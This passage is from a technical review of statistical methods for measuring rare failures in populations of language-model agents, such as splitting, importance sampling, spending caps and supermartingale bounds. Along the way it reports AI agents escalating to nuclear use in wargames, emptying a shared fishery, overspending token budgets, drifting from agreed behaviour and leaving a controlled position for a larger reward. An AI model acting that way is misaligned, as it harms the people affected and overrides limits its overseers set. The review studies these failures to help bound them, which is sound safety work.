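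These jumps are large partly because of the scoring. Non-violent escalation scores 12 points, violent escalation 28 and a nuclear action 60. The total score is an average over the eight nations, so one nuclear strike by one nation adds 7.5 points. The average score for Llama 2 in the neutral scenario was 4.4, so a single strike would more than double it. The weights grow exponentially with severity, which can turn a light tail into a heavy one. Rivera and colleagues also tried two other scoring methods.

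GPT-4 and Claude 2 took no nuclear action in 30 runs each, which puts an upper bound of 9.5% on the chance of a nuclear action in a run. About 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions in the neutral scenario were nuclear. These models are now very old, so the rates no longer matter much, but the jumps are still relevant because they show that a run can reach an extreme peak without first spending time at intermediate levels.

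### Single answers about nuclear crises

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is newer and has far more data, with about 380,000 answers from eight models. It covers 151 scenarios, with the country and wording varied and each version asked five times. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

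A model's usual behaviour was a poor predictor of its extreme behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose not to escalate more often than any other model (58% of answers), but it also had the highest rate of nuclear use (1.9%).

Jensen and colleagues also got different answers when they repeated a question. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% the model chose a nuclear option in at least one answer but not all five. A single run from each starting condition can therefore easily miss the model's worst response to that condition.

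Large samples of single answers still don't show what happens in a population. GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies. If it had an independent 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, it would use them in about 20% of games lasting 11 turns, the average length of Payne's games with a deadline. It reached the level of nuclear use in all eight of its deadline games. The scenarios differ, and accidents may have contributed, but the gap is large. One-off questions leave out how each side in a game responds to the other's last move.

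### A new mechanism beyond the observed range

The main objection to extreme value theory is that the largest values observed so far may come from a different process than the disaster of interest. In GovSim, for example, agents in games without a collapse take about half of the 100-unit pool. Suppose a researcher looked only at these games, found that one in ten had a harvest above 52 units, and fitted a curve to those largest harvests with a scale of one unit and a shape of zero. The curve would put the chance of a harvest above 95 units at less than one in a billion billion, although agents did sometimes divide up the whole pool. Ordinary harvests contain almost no information about a collapse, because a collapse is not just an unusually large ordinary harvest.

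The effect of deadlines on GPT-5.2 in Payne's games is another example. In open-ended games, its median peak was 175, and it never went above 450 against other models. Its median peak was 900 in games with a deadline.

Supporters of the method can reply that Jones and colleagues tested the fit by forecasting the worst query in large samples that they had kept out of it. If a new mechanism had often taken over between 1,000 and 90,000 queries, the forecasts would have failed more often. This is good evidence for forecasts of up to 90,000 queries from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the queries change. That could matter a great deal, since Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewordings can shift the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

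The equivalent test for a population is to fit the curve to some of the runs and predict the highest peak in the rest. Suppose a researcher fits the curve to 100 of 1,000 runs and holds back the other 900. The table shows where the highest of the 900 peaks should lie if one run in ten passes the threshold.

| True shape | Median of the highest peak, in scale units above the threshold | 95% range |
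|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3.1 | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| 0 | 4.9 | 3.2 to 8.2 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 5.4 to 35 |

One such test can distinguish a shape parameter of −0.2 from one of 0.3, but may not distinguish either from zero. Repeating the test for several populations or measured quantities would help. Jones and colleagues had 19 substances and many separate samples for each.

The test also can't detect a mechanism too rare to appear in the held-back runs. A mechanism that occurs in one run in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in the 1,000 runs. The objection therefore remains strong for the furthest extrapolations.

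How well the largest observed values predict rarer extremes depends on how the quantity can move. A backlog that reaches 33 has first passed 20 and 25, so lower peaks are informative about higher ones. But agents can launch a nuclear strike or harvest the whole pool with one decision. Before fitting a curve, a researcher should check whether the agents can go from an ordinary state past the limit in a single step. If they can, the peaks of earlier runs are weak evidence about the limit, and it is better to study how often the agents make that decision.

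## Simulation methods that make rare failures easier to measure

Fitting a curve to the highest peaks works only if the failures come from the same process as the peaks. Two other methods produce failures in the simulation itself. Splitting makes copies of the runs that have come closest to the limit. Importance sampling changes the probabilities inside the simulation so that failures become common. Both methods then correct the result for the extra failures.

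### The cost of plain repetition

An event with probability p happens once in 1/p runs on average, and by the rule of three it takes about 3/p runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. With N independent runs, the relative error of the estimate (its standard deviation divided by p) is

√[(1 − p)/(pN)].

If a failure has probability p per run, estimating p from the fraction of N independent runs that fail gives a relative standard error of about 100% when N = 1/p. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100/p runs. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) puts the requirement at about 100 billion samples. Generating that many is infeasible even for short texts from one model, let alone for whole runs of a population.

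### Splitting a rare failure into likelier steps

Splitting replaces one very unlikely event with a series of moderately unlikely ones. Take the task backlog again, with runs of 1,000 steps and a limit of 44, which about one run in a million reaches. About one run in ten reaches 16, and each further factor of ten takes between five and six more tasks, so suitable levels are 16, 22, 27, 33, 39 and 44. The researcher then proceeds as follows:

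1. Start 1,000 runs and continue each until it reaches 16 or gets to step 1,000.
2. Save the complete state of every run that reaches 16, including the step number. There should be about 100.
3. Draw 1,000 starting points at random from these saved states, so that most states serve several times. Continue each copy with fresh random numbers until it reaches 22 or gets to step 1,000.
4. Do the same for the remaining levels.
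5. Multiply the six success rates.

If 100 of the 1,000 runs succeed at every level, the estimate is 0.1 to the power 6, or one in a million. For K levels with M runs each, and a probability p_k of getting from one level to the next, López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, give the approximation

relative variance ≈ Σ (1 − p_k)/(p_k M), summed over the K levels.

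With six levels of probability 0.1 and 1,000 runs each, the squared relative error is 6 × 0.9/100 = 0.054, so the relative error is about 23%. Plain repetition needs about 18.5 million runs for the same precision. Splitting needs 6,000, and most of them are shorter because they start partway through. But the levels have to be close enough together. With the same total number of runs, two levels of probability 0.001 with 3,000 runs each would give a relative error of 82%.

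The 23% is calculated as if the levels were independent, but copies of one saved run share its past. In the example, the roughly 100 runs that reach the limit descend from only about 27 of the original 1,000, even if every copy has the same chance of advancing. If some histories are much more likely than others to lead to the limit, the true error can be far larger than 23%. The safest way to measure it is to repeat the whole procedure several times and see how much the estimates vary.

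López tested splitting on the simulated wireless network, where a failure means that the delay stays above its threshold for a grace period of five seconds. The first two levels were reached when the delay hit a tenth of the threshold and then the threshold itself, and the last two when it had stayed above the threshold for half the grace period and then all of it. The budget of five million time steps would allow 4,167 plain runs, so the smallest nonzero estimate from plain runs would be 2.4 in 10,000. With the same budget, splitting gave estimates several orders of magnitude lower.

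### Splitting with language models

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used splitting to estimate how often a prompt makes a model write an excessively long response. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the levels were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens. From 3,700 responses, they estimated that the chance of reaching 20,000 tokens was 3.35 in 10,000. By the formula above, the relative error of this estimate would be at least 17%. With plain sampling, 3,700 responses would include only one or two that long, and the relative error would be about 90%.

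The prompts were artificial strings of tokens, so the result doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. Eshra and colleagues checked the method's accuracy in only four cases, all common enough to measure by plain sampling. The estimates agreed in those cases, but this is weaker evidence that the method is accurate for much rarer events.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, used a variant that pauses all unfinished texts at fixed points instead of waiting for a run to reach a level. It then sorts the texts into groups and gives each group roughly the same number of copies. Each text carries a weight, and its copies share that weight. Suppose 95 of 100 texts look harmless and five look dangerous. The method would continue 50 copies from each group, with a weight of 0.019 for each harmless copy and 0.001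 for each dangerous one. If ten of the dangerous copies end in a failure and no others do, the estimated failure probability is 10 × 0.001, or 1%.

The estimate is unbiased however the researcher forms the groups, meaning that its average over many repetitions is correct, but a single estimate can still be far off. In one test, a small model continued a children's story, and about 1.24 in 100,000 continuations were toxic. Each estimate used 14,336 samples.

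| How the method grouped unfinished stories | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Estimates of exactly zero | Efficiency compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model's internal state, later by toxicity score | 1.29 | 2.9% | 2.16 times |
| By toxicity score throughout | 1.86 | 5.9% | 0.38 times |
| At random | 2.14 | 91.2% | 0.18 times |

A plausible measure of progress therefore did worse than no method at all. Liu and colleagues explain that a toxicity score measures how toxic the text already is, and an early fragment usually contains no sign of what comes later. The best version only halved the number of samples needed, and the standard deviation of a single estimate was still about one and a half times the true value. The figure of 1.24 is uncertain by more than a quarter because it is based on about 13 toxic stories in a million.

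### Importance sampling

Importance sampling changes the process instead of copying runs. In the backlog, a researcher could swap the two probabilities, so that the backlog rises with probability 0.6 and falls with probability 0.4. It now climbs easily, and each simulated excursion needs a weight to correct for this:

weight = probability in the original process / probability in the changed process.

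Every upward step multiplies the weight by 0.4/0.6 and every downward step by 0.6/0.4. An excursion that climbs from 1 to 44 always has 43 more upward steps than downward ones, so its weight is (2/3)^43, or 1 in 37 million. A third of the changed excursions reach 44 before returning to 0, so the estimated chance per excursion is a third of that weight, or about 9 in a billion, which is correct. With 1,000 excursions the relative error is 4.5%. Plain repetition would need about 56 billion excursions for the same accuracy.

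The method works so well here because every failure has the same weight. A different population might fail in one run in a million, with 10% of the failures following a slow route and 90% a sudden one. The changed process makes the slow failure happen in half of all runs but the sudden one in only 1 in 100,000. With 1,000 runs, there is a 99% chance that no sudden failure appears. In that case the estimate is about 1 in 10 million, a tenth of the true value, yet the error calculated from the spread of the observed weights is only 3%. In the remaining 1% of cases, a single sudden failure with a huge weight raises the estimate to about 90 times the true value.

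Yang and colleagues split the relative variance into two parts that describe this problem:

relative variance = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

Here r is the share of changed runs that fail, and D measures how unevenly the change boosts different kinds of failure. D is zero if it boosts them all equally. In the example, r is 0.5 but D is about 40,500, so the true relative error is about 900%. The researcher can't learn this from the observed weights, because the failures with the largest weights are the most likely to be missing from the sample.

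A changed process also suits only the definition of failure it was built for. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, so that more stories counted as toxic, and reused the old samples to estimate the new probability. The true probability was 2.89 in 10,000. Two importance-sampling methods gave 1.13 and 1.21, while the versions of Weighted Ensemble guided by internal states gave 2.85 to 2.95. Being able to reuse samples under a new definition is an advantage in studies of misconduct, where researchers often decide what counts as a failure only after reading the logs.

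### Changed models and biased selection

Yang and colleagues trained a changed copy of a model to produce a rare event often, then reweighted its output. They tested this on events whose true probability they could calculate, such as GPT-2 Small using a particular token somewhere in a 50-token text. For ten events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method needed about 1,103 samples to get 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with about 92 million for plain sampling.

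Training the changed copy took another 38,400 samples per event. When all computation was counted, the gain for these events fell from about 84,000 times to about 950 times. The gain was much smaller for events in which three tokens had to appear in any order, because these can happen in many more ways. The best gain for these events was 196 times in samples and 11 times in total computation. For the most common of them, with a probability of 0.66%, the method took about 150 times as much computation as plain sampling.

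Another method leaves the model unchanged and biases which of its outputs are kept. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used it in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* to estimate how often a tiny model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. Their program repeatedly cut a finished story at some point, had the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the result by a rule that favoured extreme readability scores. They ran it at several strengths of bias and combined the results into one estimate for the original model.

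For comparison, they generated 4.2 million stories directly, using about the same number of tokens. Biased selection measured probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct generation did, with much smaller relative uncertainty in the tail. But some estimates furthest into the tail changed by almost 100% when the sampling ran twice as long, so they are probably reliable only to the nearest power of ten. The search also found a failure that few people would have thought to look for, in which the model repeats a syllable dozens of times and still assigns the text a high probability.

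Readability changes gradually from one story to the next, so the program can measure its progress. When Yang and colleagues applied the method to rare tokens, which a text either contains or doesn't, it found no events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. Dorman and colleagues likewise say that all-or-nothing events need a smooth substitute measure that correlates with them.

### Saving and restarting a population

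These studies all concern single models, as do the language-model estimators that Liu and colleagues review. As of December 2026, no published work appears to apply splitting or importance sampling to a population of language-model agents.

Splitting looks like the easier of the two to adapt. It needs a simulator that can stop, save its state and continue from there with new randomness. An agent's language model normally stores nothing between calls and works from the text that the program sends it, so most of the state is in files that a researcher can copy. For a town like Emergence World, the copy would have to include every agent's memories and diary, unread messages, credits, energy, positions, damaged buildings, open votes and the clock. If the copy lost one agent's memory of a theft, the restarted agents would retaliate less and the estimate would be too low.

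The saved state must also include anything that the definition of failure depends on. López's simulator, for example, stores how many steps in a row the delay has been above the threshold, because a restored run would otherwise restart the grace period. Nobody can rewind live news or internet access, so a researcher could replace them with recordings. To check that saving works, the researcher can interrupt some ordinary runs halfway, restore all of them, and compare their outcomes with those of uninterrupted runs.

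Copies of a saved state must also be able to diverge. If the agents run at temperature 0 and the environment has no randomness, all copies continue in nearly the same way, and copying adds almost no information. Eshra and colleagues ran their open models without random sampling and varied the prompts to avoid this problem. For a population, that would mean searching over starting conditions and estimating the share that lead to a failure.

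Importance sampling is harder because the weight is a product over everything the agents write. Suppose a changed model randomly raises or lowers the weight by about 1% per call. Over the 275,000 calls in a *SocioVerse2* run, these changes would typically compound to a factor of about 190 in either direction, so a few runs would dominate the estimate. The researcher also needs the exact probability of each response under both models, which many commercial providers don't reveal.

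Changing the probabilities of random events in the environment is more practical, because the researcher knows the original probabilities. In Payne's nuclear games, one could raise the chance of an accident from 5% to 50%, but only on turns when a model has chosen an action that an accident could turn into full nuclear war. On those turns, an accident would multiply the weight by 0.1, and no accident would multiply it by 1.9. This would measure the risk from accidents more precisely, but not the risk that a model chooses full nuclear war itself.

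Both families also estimate the chance of crossing the limit before a fixed time horizon. Without a horizon, the backlog would be certain to reach every level eventually, so all six success rates would be 1. Extending an estimate beyond its horizon still requires an assumption about the hazard.

Splitting still takes a lot of computation for a large population. Using only 30 runs per level to save computation raises the relative error in the one-in-a-million example to about 134%. It also leaves a 23% chance that no run advances at some level, which makes the estimate zero. But an estimate within a few powers of ten may still be useful, since 180 plain runs would almost certainly contain no failure.

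### How a wrong progress measure hides sudden failures

Splitting uses a progress measure to choose which runs to copy. López and Azarbahram recommend a measure that rises on average as failure gets closer and gives an early warning. The ideal measure would be the probability of eventual failure from the current state, but Yang and colleagues point out that computing it at the start of a run means solving the original problem.

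For a fishery, the obvious choice is how far the stock has fallen. This would work for slow overfishing but not for the single-round collapses in GovSim, where the stock had not declined beforehand. Suppose that the stock declines slowly through six levels in one run in a million, and collapses suddenly from a full pool in one run in 10,000. With 1,000 runs in the first stage, there is a 90% chance that none has a sudden collapse. If none does, the researcher would report a risk of about one in a million with an estimated error of 23%, when the true risk is about 100 times higher.

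In the other 10% of cases, one sudden collapse raises the estimate to about 1 in 1,000, which is ten times too high. The average over many repetitions is still correct, but a proof that the method is unbiased doesn't make a single estimate reliable. Using the same effort for 6,000 plain runs would have given a 45% chance of seeing a sudden collapse.

Researchers should therefore do many plain runs alongside the splitting and read the logs of any failures to see which route led to each one. They can also repeat the splitting with a different progress measure, such as how often the agents talk about taking everything. If the two estimates differ by more than their margins of error can explain, splitting has missed something with at least one of the measures. Agreement is less informative, because splitting may miss the same route with both.

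When a single decision can cause the failure, researchers may not need a progress measure. Yang and colleagues calculated the true probabilities of their rare events by reading off the probability that the model assigned to the rare token at every position in a text, and adding these up until the token appeared or the text ended. Every text then contributes to the estimate, and for the rarest events with GPT-2 Small the relative error was 0.74%. In a fishery where one agent can empty the pool, a researcher could do the same with the probability of that harvest. If it were one in a million in each of 120 rounds, the sum would be 1.2 in 10,000, even if no run collapsed. The method would help less with agents that reason before they act. By the time such an agent writes down its harvest, its reasoning has usually determined the amount, so the probability of emptying the pool is close to 0 in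 almost every run and close to 1 in a few.

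## Long-run limits derived from the rules of the system

Rare-event simulation can measure very small probabilities, but only up to a fixed horizon. A claim about unlimited time needs an argument about the rules that produce each step. The simplest such argument is induction. If a quantity starts within a limit and no step can take it past that limit, it always stays within it.

If the GovSim fishery program refused any catch that brought the round's total above 50 of the 100 units in a full pool, at least 50 units would remain after every round, and the pool would grow back to 100 before the next one. The pool would never collapse, however much the agents tried to catch and however long they played, and we would know this without running a simulation.

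### Hard caps

A hard cap is a limit that software enforces without relying on the agents' cooperation. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, capped spending on model calls at $160 for a whole experiment. The program checked the cap before each call and would have aborted the experiment rather than exceed it, but the final bill was $138.76.

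The guarantee rests on three premises:

- The program checks the limit before the quantity changes.
- Every route by which the quantity can change passes through the check.
- The counter measures the quantity that matters.

The first premise often fails for tokens. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, point out that a program learns how many tokens a call has used only after the call ends. They gave teams of three agents fixed budgets in 50 trials. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the program stopped it. Such a cap limits total use only to the budget plus the largest possible call, or the budget plus one such call per agent if several agents can call at once.

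*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 incidents in which agents overspent and tests a stricter method. Before each call, the program reserves a cautious estimate of the cost and refuses the call if the remaining budget doesn't cover it. This guarantees that spending stays within the budget only if the estimate is never too low. The guarantee does not cover reasoning models because providers also charge for hidden reasoning tokens, which the usual output limit does not restrict.

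Khan also shows how the second premise can fail when agents share a budget. If several agents read the balance before any has deducted its own spending, they can all spend the same money. A program with this flaw went over budget in all 30 trials. Three versions that handled the shared balance correctly each stayed within budget in all 30 trials.

Even a perfect cap limits only the quantity it applies to. A cap on tokens, for example, doesn't stop an agent from deleting a database or threatening a neighbour, because either can take very few tokens. A cap on the total number of actions also helps limit other risks, because it makes the population's lifetime finite. If at most 4,096 actions can ever happen, and each has at most a one-in-a-million chance of crossing some other limit regardless of what happened before, the chance that the limit is ever crossed is at most 0.41%. A budget that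 refills every month doesn't give this bound, because the total number of actions can keep growing.

### Agents that start other agents

Populations whose agents can launch new agents need a cap most, because they can grow without limit. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) models such a population as a branching process, in which each agent launches a random number of others. In one set of simulations, each agent made eight requests to launch another agent, and an approver granted each request with a fixed probability. When agents launched an average of 0.9 others, no population reached 100,000 agents. When the average was 1.1, 21% of populations did, even though the approver refused 86% of requests. The refusal rate therefore can't show whether growth is limited unless we also know how many requests each agent makes.

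At two children per agent, 90% of populations reached 100,000. A cap of 4,096 activations in total contained all of them.

If agents have fewer than one child each on average, there is a long-run limit even without a cap. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) applies the same kind of model to agents that inherit the authority to act. If each has R such children on average and R is below 1, the expected total over all time, including the first agent, is 1/(1 − R), which is 10 for R = 0.9. At most 1% of these populations can ever total 1,000 agents or more, because otherwise the average would be above 10. The calculation assumes that agents reproduce independently and at the same rate forever, and the paper makes these independence assumptions only in its simplified model.

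### A score that falls on average whenever it is high

Most quantities have no cap and don't die out. For these, a researcher can look for a score V that is never negative, such as the number of open disputes in a town, and check how it changes on average in one step. The Foster-Lyapunov condition requires a level K and a number ε > 0 such that

E[V(next state) | current state] ≤ V(current state) − ε, whenever V(current state) > K.

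From states with V at or below K, the expected next score must also stay below some fixed number. The state must include everything that affects the next step, and the one-step rule must stay the same over time. The population's score then keeps returning to K or below forever. From a score of v, the return takes at most v/ε steps on average, because each step above K lowers the score by at least ε on average and the score can't go below zero. If disputes fall by half a dispute per day on average whenever there are more than ten, a town with 60 disputes returns to ten within 120 days on average.

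Engineers use this to design networks that handle queues of requests. *Scheduling using Interactive Optimization Oracles for Constrained Queueing Networks* (2014), for example, calls a network stable because its total queue length returns to a bounded range infinitely often with probability 1.

A population that keeps returning to that range can still cross a limit between returns, as the task backlog showed. Suppose that after each return, the population has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of crossing the limit before it returns again. The chance that it has never crossed is then at most 5% after about 3,000 returns, and falls towards zero because the theorem guarantees that the population will keep returning forever.

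Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, use a similar rule for language-model agents. Their drift score D measures how far an agent has moved from its agreed behaviour, from 0 to 1. In their model, the score changes according to

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW.

Here α is the rate at which the agent drifts, γ is the rate at which corrections pull it back, and σ dW is random noise. The score's long-run average is α/γ. Bhardwaj and colleagues' design rule is that γ should exceed α, which keeps the expected score below 1 indefinitely. This guarantee is weak because it covers only the average, and the score can't exceed 1 by definition.

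With α = 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 0.15 and time measured in turns, the score averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the limit is 0.8, Bhardwaj and colleagues' tail formula gives at most a 0.034% chance that the score is above it at a given moment in the long run. Yet in the same model the score first reaches 0.8 after about 4,000 turns on average.

A downward drift can still delay a crossing for a very long time. The negative drift theorem in *Drift Analysis* (2017) shows that the time needed to cross an interval against a steady drift grows exponentially with the interval's width. The theorem also requires the probability of a jump to fall exponentially with its size, as *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) states. Agents that can empty a pool or launch a nuclear strike in one decision may well violate this condition.

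### A score that never rises on average

A stronger condition gives a limit that can hold for all time. A supermartingale is a quantity M whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never above its current value. If M is also never negative, Ville's inequality applies:

P(M ever reaches L) ≤ M₀/L, where M₀ is the starting value.

Markov's inequality gives the same bound at a single time. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) explains that Ville's inequality extends it to an infinite horizon.

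The proof uses a frozen score, which matches the original score until it first reaches L and then stays at the value it has at that moment. The frozen score still never rises on average, so its expected value at any step t is at most M₀. The frozen score is at least L if the original has reached L by step t, and at least zero otherwise. Its expected value is therefore at least L × P(M reaches L by step t), so this probability is at most M₀/L. The bound doesn't depend on t, so it also holds for the probability that M ever reaches L.

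To use this for safety, a researcher needs a score that is at least L whenever the population crosses its actual limit. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) scales the score so that L is 1. The probability that the population never crosses the limit is then at least 1 minus the starting score.

Suppose each agent makes eight attempts to start another agent, succeeds once on average, and then stops. The number of agents in the current generation is never negative and doesn't rise on average. A population that starts with one agent therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever having 100 or more agents in one generation, and one that starts with five has at most a 5% chance. The 1% bound is nearly exact because the population eventually either dies out or reaches 100. The true chance is slightly lower only because the first generation to reach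 100 usually exceeds it.

If agents have 0.9 children on average, the same bound still holds, but the score 1.265^Z − 1, where Z is the number of agents in the current generation, gives a much lower one. This score also never rises on average.

| Average children | Score | Chance of ever having 20 agents in a generation | Chance of ever having 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z | At most 5% | At most 1% |
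| 0.9 | Z | At most 5% | At most 1% |
| 0.9 | 1.265^Z − 1 | At most 0.24% | At most 1 in 60 billion |

The condition has to hold in every state that the population can reach before it crosses the limit. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) notes that requiring it at every step can make a suitable score hard to find, and that a relaxed version is available for a bounded time horizon. If the score may rise by up to c per step on average, the chance that it reaches L within T steps is at most (M₀ + cT)/L.

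Suppose agents have one child on average, but a user also launches a new agent about once every 100 generations. The number of agents then rises by an average of 0.01 per generation. The chance of reaching 100 agents within 1,000 generations is at most (1 + 10)/100, or 11%, but by 9,900 generations this bound has risen to 100%. No other score can keep the bound below 100% indefinitely, because each newly launched agent has an almost 1% chance that its descendants reach 100, and eventually this will happen.

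The same problem affects any population whose chance of crossing its limit never falls below some positive minimum, so no valid score for it can start below L. Populations of agents that can take a harmful action at any step probably have this problem.

A per-step guarantee with probability below 1 also covers only a limited number of steps for a given total risk. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) considers conversations that remain safe at each turn with probability at least β. To keep the total risk below ξ, its simplest formula allows at most ξ/(1 − β) turns. With β = 0.9999 and ξ = 0.01, the limit is 100 turns.

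### What simulation can add to a proof

A researcher can test a one-step condition without long runs by saving the population in some state, running it from there for a single step many times, and averaging the change in the score. If the score clearly rises on average in one reachable state where the condition should hold, the proof fails. The population may still be bounded, but showing this would require a different score.

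Confirming the condition is much harder. If agents have 0.95 children on average, it takes about 900 independent agents to reduce the 95% margin of error to 0.05, the distance from the threshold of 1. If the true average is 0.99, it takes about 23,000.

These estimates can be badly wrong if a few rare agents start very many others. Suppose agents have 0.9 children on average, except for one in 10,000 that writes a faulty loop and starts 2,000. These exceptions raise the overall average to 1.1, which is enough for the population to grow without limit. A sample of 900 agents has a 91% chance of containing no such loop. A cap on the number of children per agent would remove this problem, so it is worth combining caps with statistical arguments.

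Simulation also can't test states it never visits. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) hypothesizes that agents rarely come up with a harmful shortcut themselves but readily continue one they receive from others. If so, ordinary runs would contain very few states in which a shortcut is already circulating, and those are the states where misconduct rises. A researcher can create some of them by placing a shortcut in the agents' messages or shared files. But nobody can list all such states, and the proof needs the condition to hold in every one the population can reach.

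It is hard to define a state when agents have memories. Two towns may have the same disputes, credits and buildings, but in one of them an agent remembers a theft and plans to retaliate. Suppose disputes rise by 5 per day on the 5% of days when there is a grudge and fall by 1 per day otherwise. The average change is −0.7 per day, but the condition fails whenever there is a grudge, and disputes can keep rising for weeks if the grudge lasts that long.

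The problem is manageable when agents have small memories. Flint and colleagues describe a population by the share of agents with each possible memory. With two words and five remembered meetings, an agent can have at most 1,024 possible full memories. An agent with a long diary has far too many possible memories to list. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) may help here, because it measured how past interactions affect agents' decisions and found that the effect fades enough to ignore older interactions. That result comes mainly from one model, and it may not apply to agents that can look up an old diary entry.

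### When the one-step rule changes

All these arguments apply the same one-step rule repeatedly. In practice, the operator updates the model, adds agents, connects separate agents or gives them new tools, and each change can alter the rule.

The number of connections between agents can determine whether an error dies out or keeps spreading. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) tracked one error as it spread among agents. In 36 paired tasks, adding links increased the number of agents that picked up the error directly, while the share of exposed neighbours that adopted it stayed constant. If that share is 30%, an agent that exposes two neighbours to an error infects 0.6 of them on average, and the error dies out. With four neighbours, it infects 1.2 on average, and the error can keep spreading through a large network, even though no agent has become more likely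 to adopt an error it sees.

Changing the model can have a similar effect. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, replacing the model with a closely related one shifted the result for the whole population. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore limit their reliability certificates to the model versions, task mix and network for which they collected data. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) calls for re-estimating the underlying probabilities when conditions keep drifting.

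A supermartingale bound can be restarted after each change, but the new bound starts from the current score and adds to the earlier ones. If each new version's bound is 1%, the combined bound is 12% after twelve versions and 100% after a hundred, at which point it guarantees nothing. A claim about unlimited time would need the bounds for all future versions to add up to less than 1. This could happen if each new version had half the bound of the one before, but few operators could promise that.

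Hard caps are the most robust to such changes because their proof doesn't depend on how the agents behave. For example, a spending cap still holds after a model update, but it fails if a new tool lets agents spend money that the counter doesn't record.

### A pre-registered test of two theorems

Whether a theorem applies to a population of language-model agents is partly an empirical question. Qian publicly fixed two predictions, their accepted margins and the rules for judging them, then tested the predictions on Claude Opus 4.8 agents. Both predictions follow from premises about how agents behave, though neither is a bound of the kind discussed above.

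The first concerns betting markets. The world has eight equally likely states, and each agent receives a signal about the true one, such as one of three binary digits. The agent states a probability for each state and splits its bets in the same proportions. The winners share the pool. An agent's expected growth in wealth per round is

G = E[ln(its bet on the true state / the average bet on the true state)].

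The average bet is the same for all agents, so it cancels when we subtract one agent's growth from another's. If both agents update their probabilities perfectly, the difference in growth equals the difference in the information they have. For real agents this equality is a prediction, because their stated probabilities may be wrong.

Qian allowed a deviation of 0.05 nats (a fair coin toss contains 0.69 nats). The largest deviation across four arrangements of signals was just within this limit, at 0.0457. Qian calculated the bets from the stated probabilities, so the test mainly shows that those probabilities were accurate.

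A related prediction failed in live markets where agents chose their own bets. Two agents with identical information should have ended with equal wealth, but did so in only two of the four markets that could be scored. The prediction assumed that agents with the same beliefs place the same bets, but random sampling sometimes led the two to bet differently. Because the agents often bet everything on one state, an agent that lost such a bet had nothing left and could not recover.

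The second prediction came from a smooth model of a population under two incentives. Twenty agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions, numbered from 0 to 15. A reward peaked at position 12, where it paid 12g, and a control bonus γ was paid at position 0. There was also a small bonus for choosing the same position as neighbours. In the model, the agents' average distance from position 0 is proportional to

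V × g/γ,

where V is the variance of their positions. The derivation requires the agents to remain spread out. Qian had set the minimum for V at 5.31, a quarter of its value when agents are scattered evenly.

None of the 72 runs met the criterion. The largest V was 4.85 and the median was zero, because the agents gathered in one place. Under the rules fixed beforehand, Qian concluded that the experiment could not answer the question. The next table shows the results for a control bonus of 6.

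| Peak reward | Runs that ended at or near position 0 | Average distance from position 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 8 of 8 | 0.0 |
| 8.4 | 1 of 8 | 10.6 |
| 24.0 | 0 of 8 | 11.9 |

The population jumped from one end to the other once the peak reward exceeded the control bonus. With V held constant, the smooth model would predict that the distance nearly triples from each row to the next.

Near that boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed. In each of the three conditions where the peak reward was 1.3 to 1.5 times the control bonus, one run ended almost at position 0 while most of the others gathered around the reward peak. Qian suggests that random sampling early in a run can decide which end the agents reach. But the exception was seed 5 in all three conditions, and most other seeds also ended in nearly the same place each time, so something the seed fixed at the start may matter more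 than later chance. If so, the three exceptions are closer to one independent observation than to three.

In follow-up runs that Qian labels exploratory, raising the control bonus from 6 to 6.5 with a peak reward of 8.4 did not increase compliance, although the smooth model predicts a small increase. Cutting the peak reward to 2.4 moved the agents to position 0 in all eight runs.

The market theorem was useful because it assumes accurate probabilities, and these agents' probabilities were nearly accurate. The population model's premise did not hold for them, so its mathematics could be correct and still predict nothing about their behaviour. Qian concludes that the spread-out regime seems to be absent at every level of capability tested. The tests covered Claude Opus 4.8 and, in earlier experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, all in similar games, and the bonus for joining neighbours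 itself encourages agents to gather. Smooth models can work elsewhere, as De Marzo and colleagues' fitted opinion curve did for their populations.
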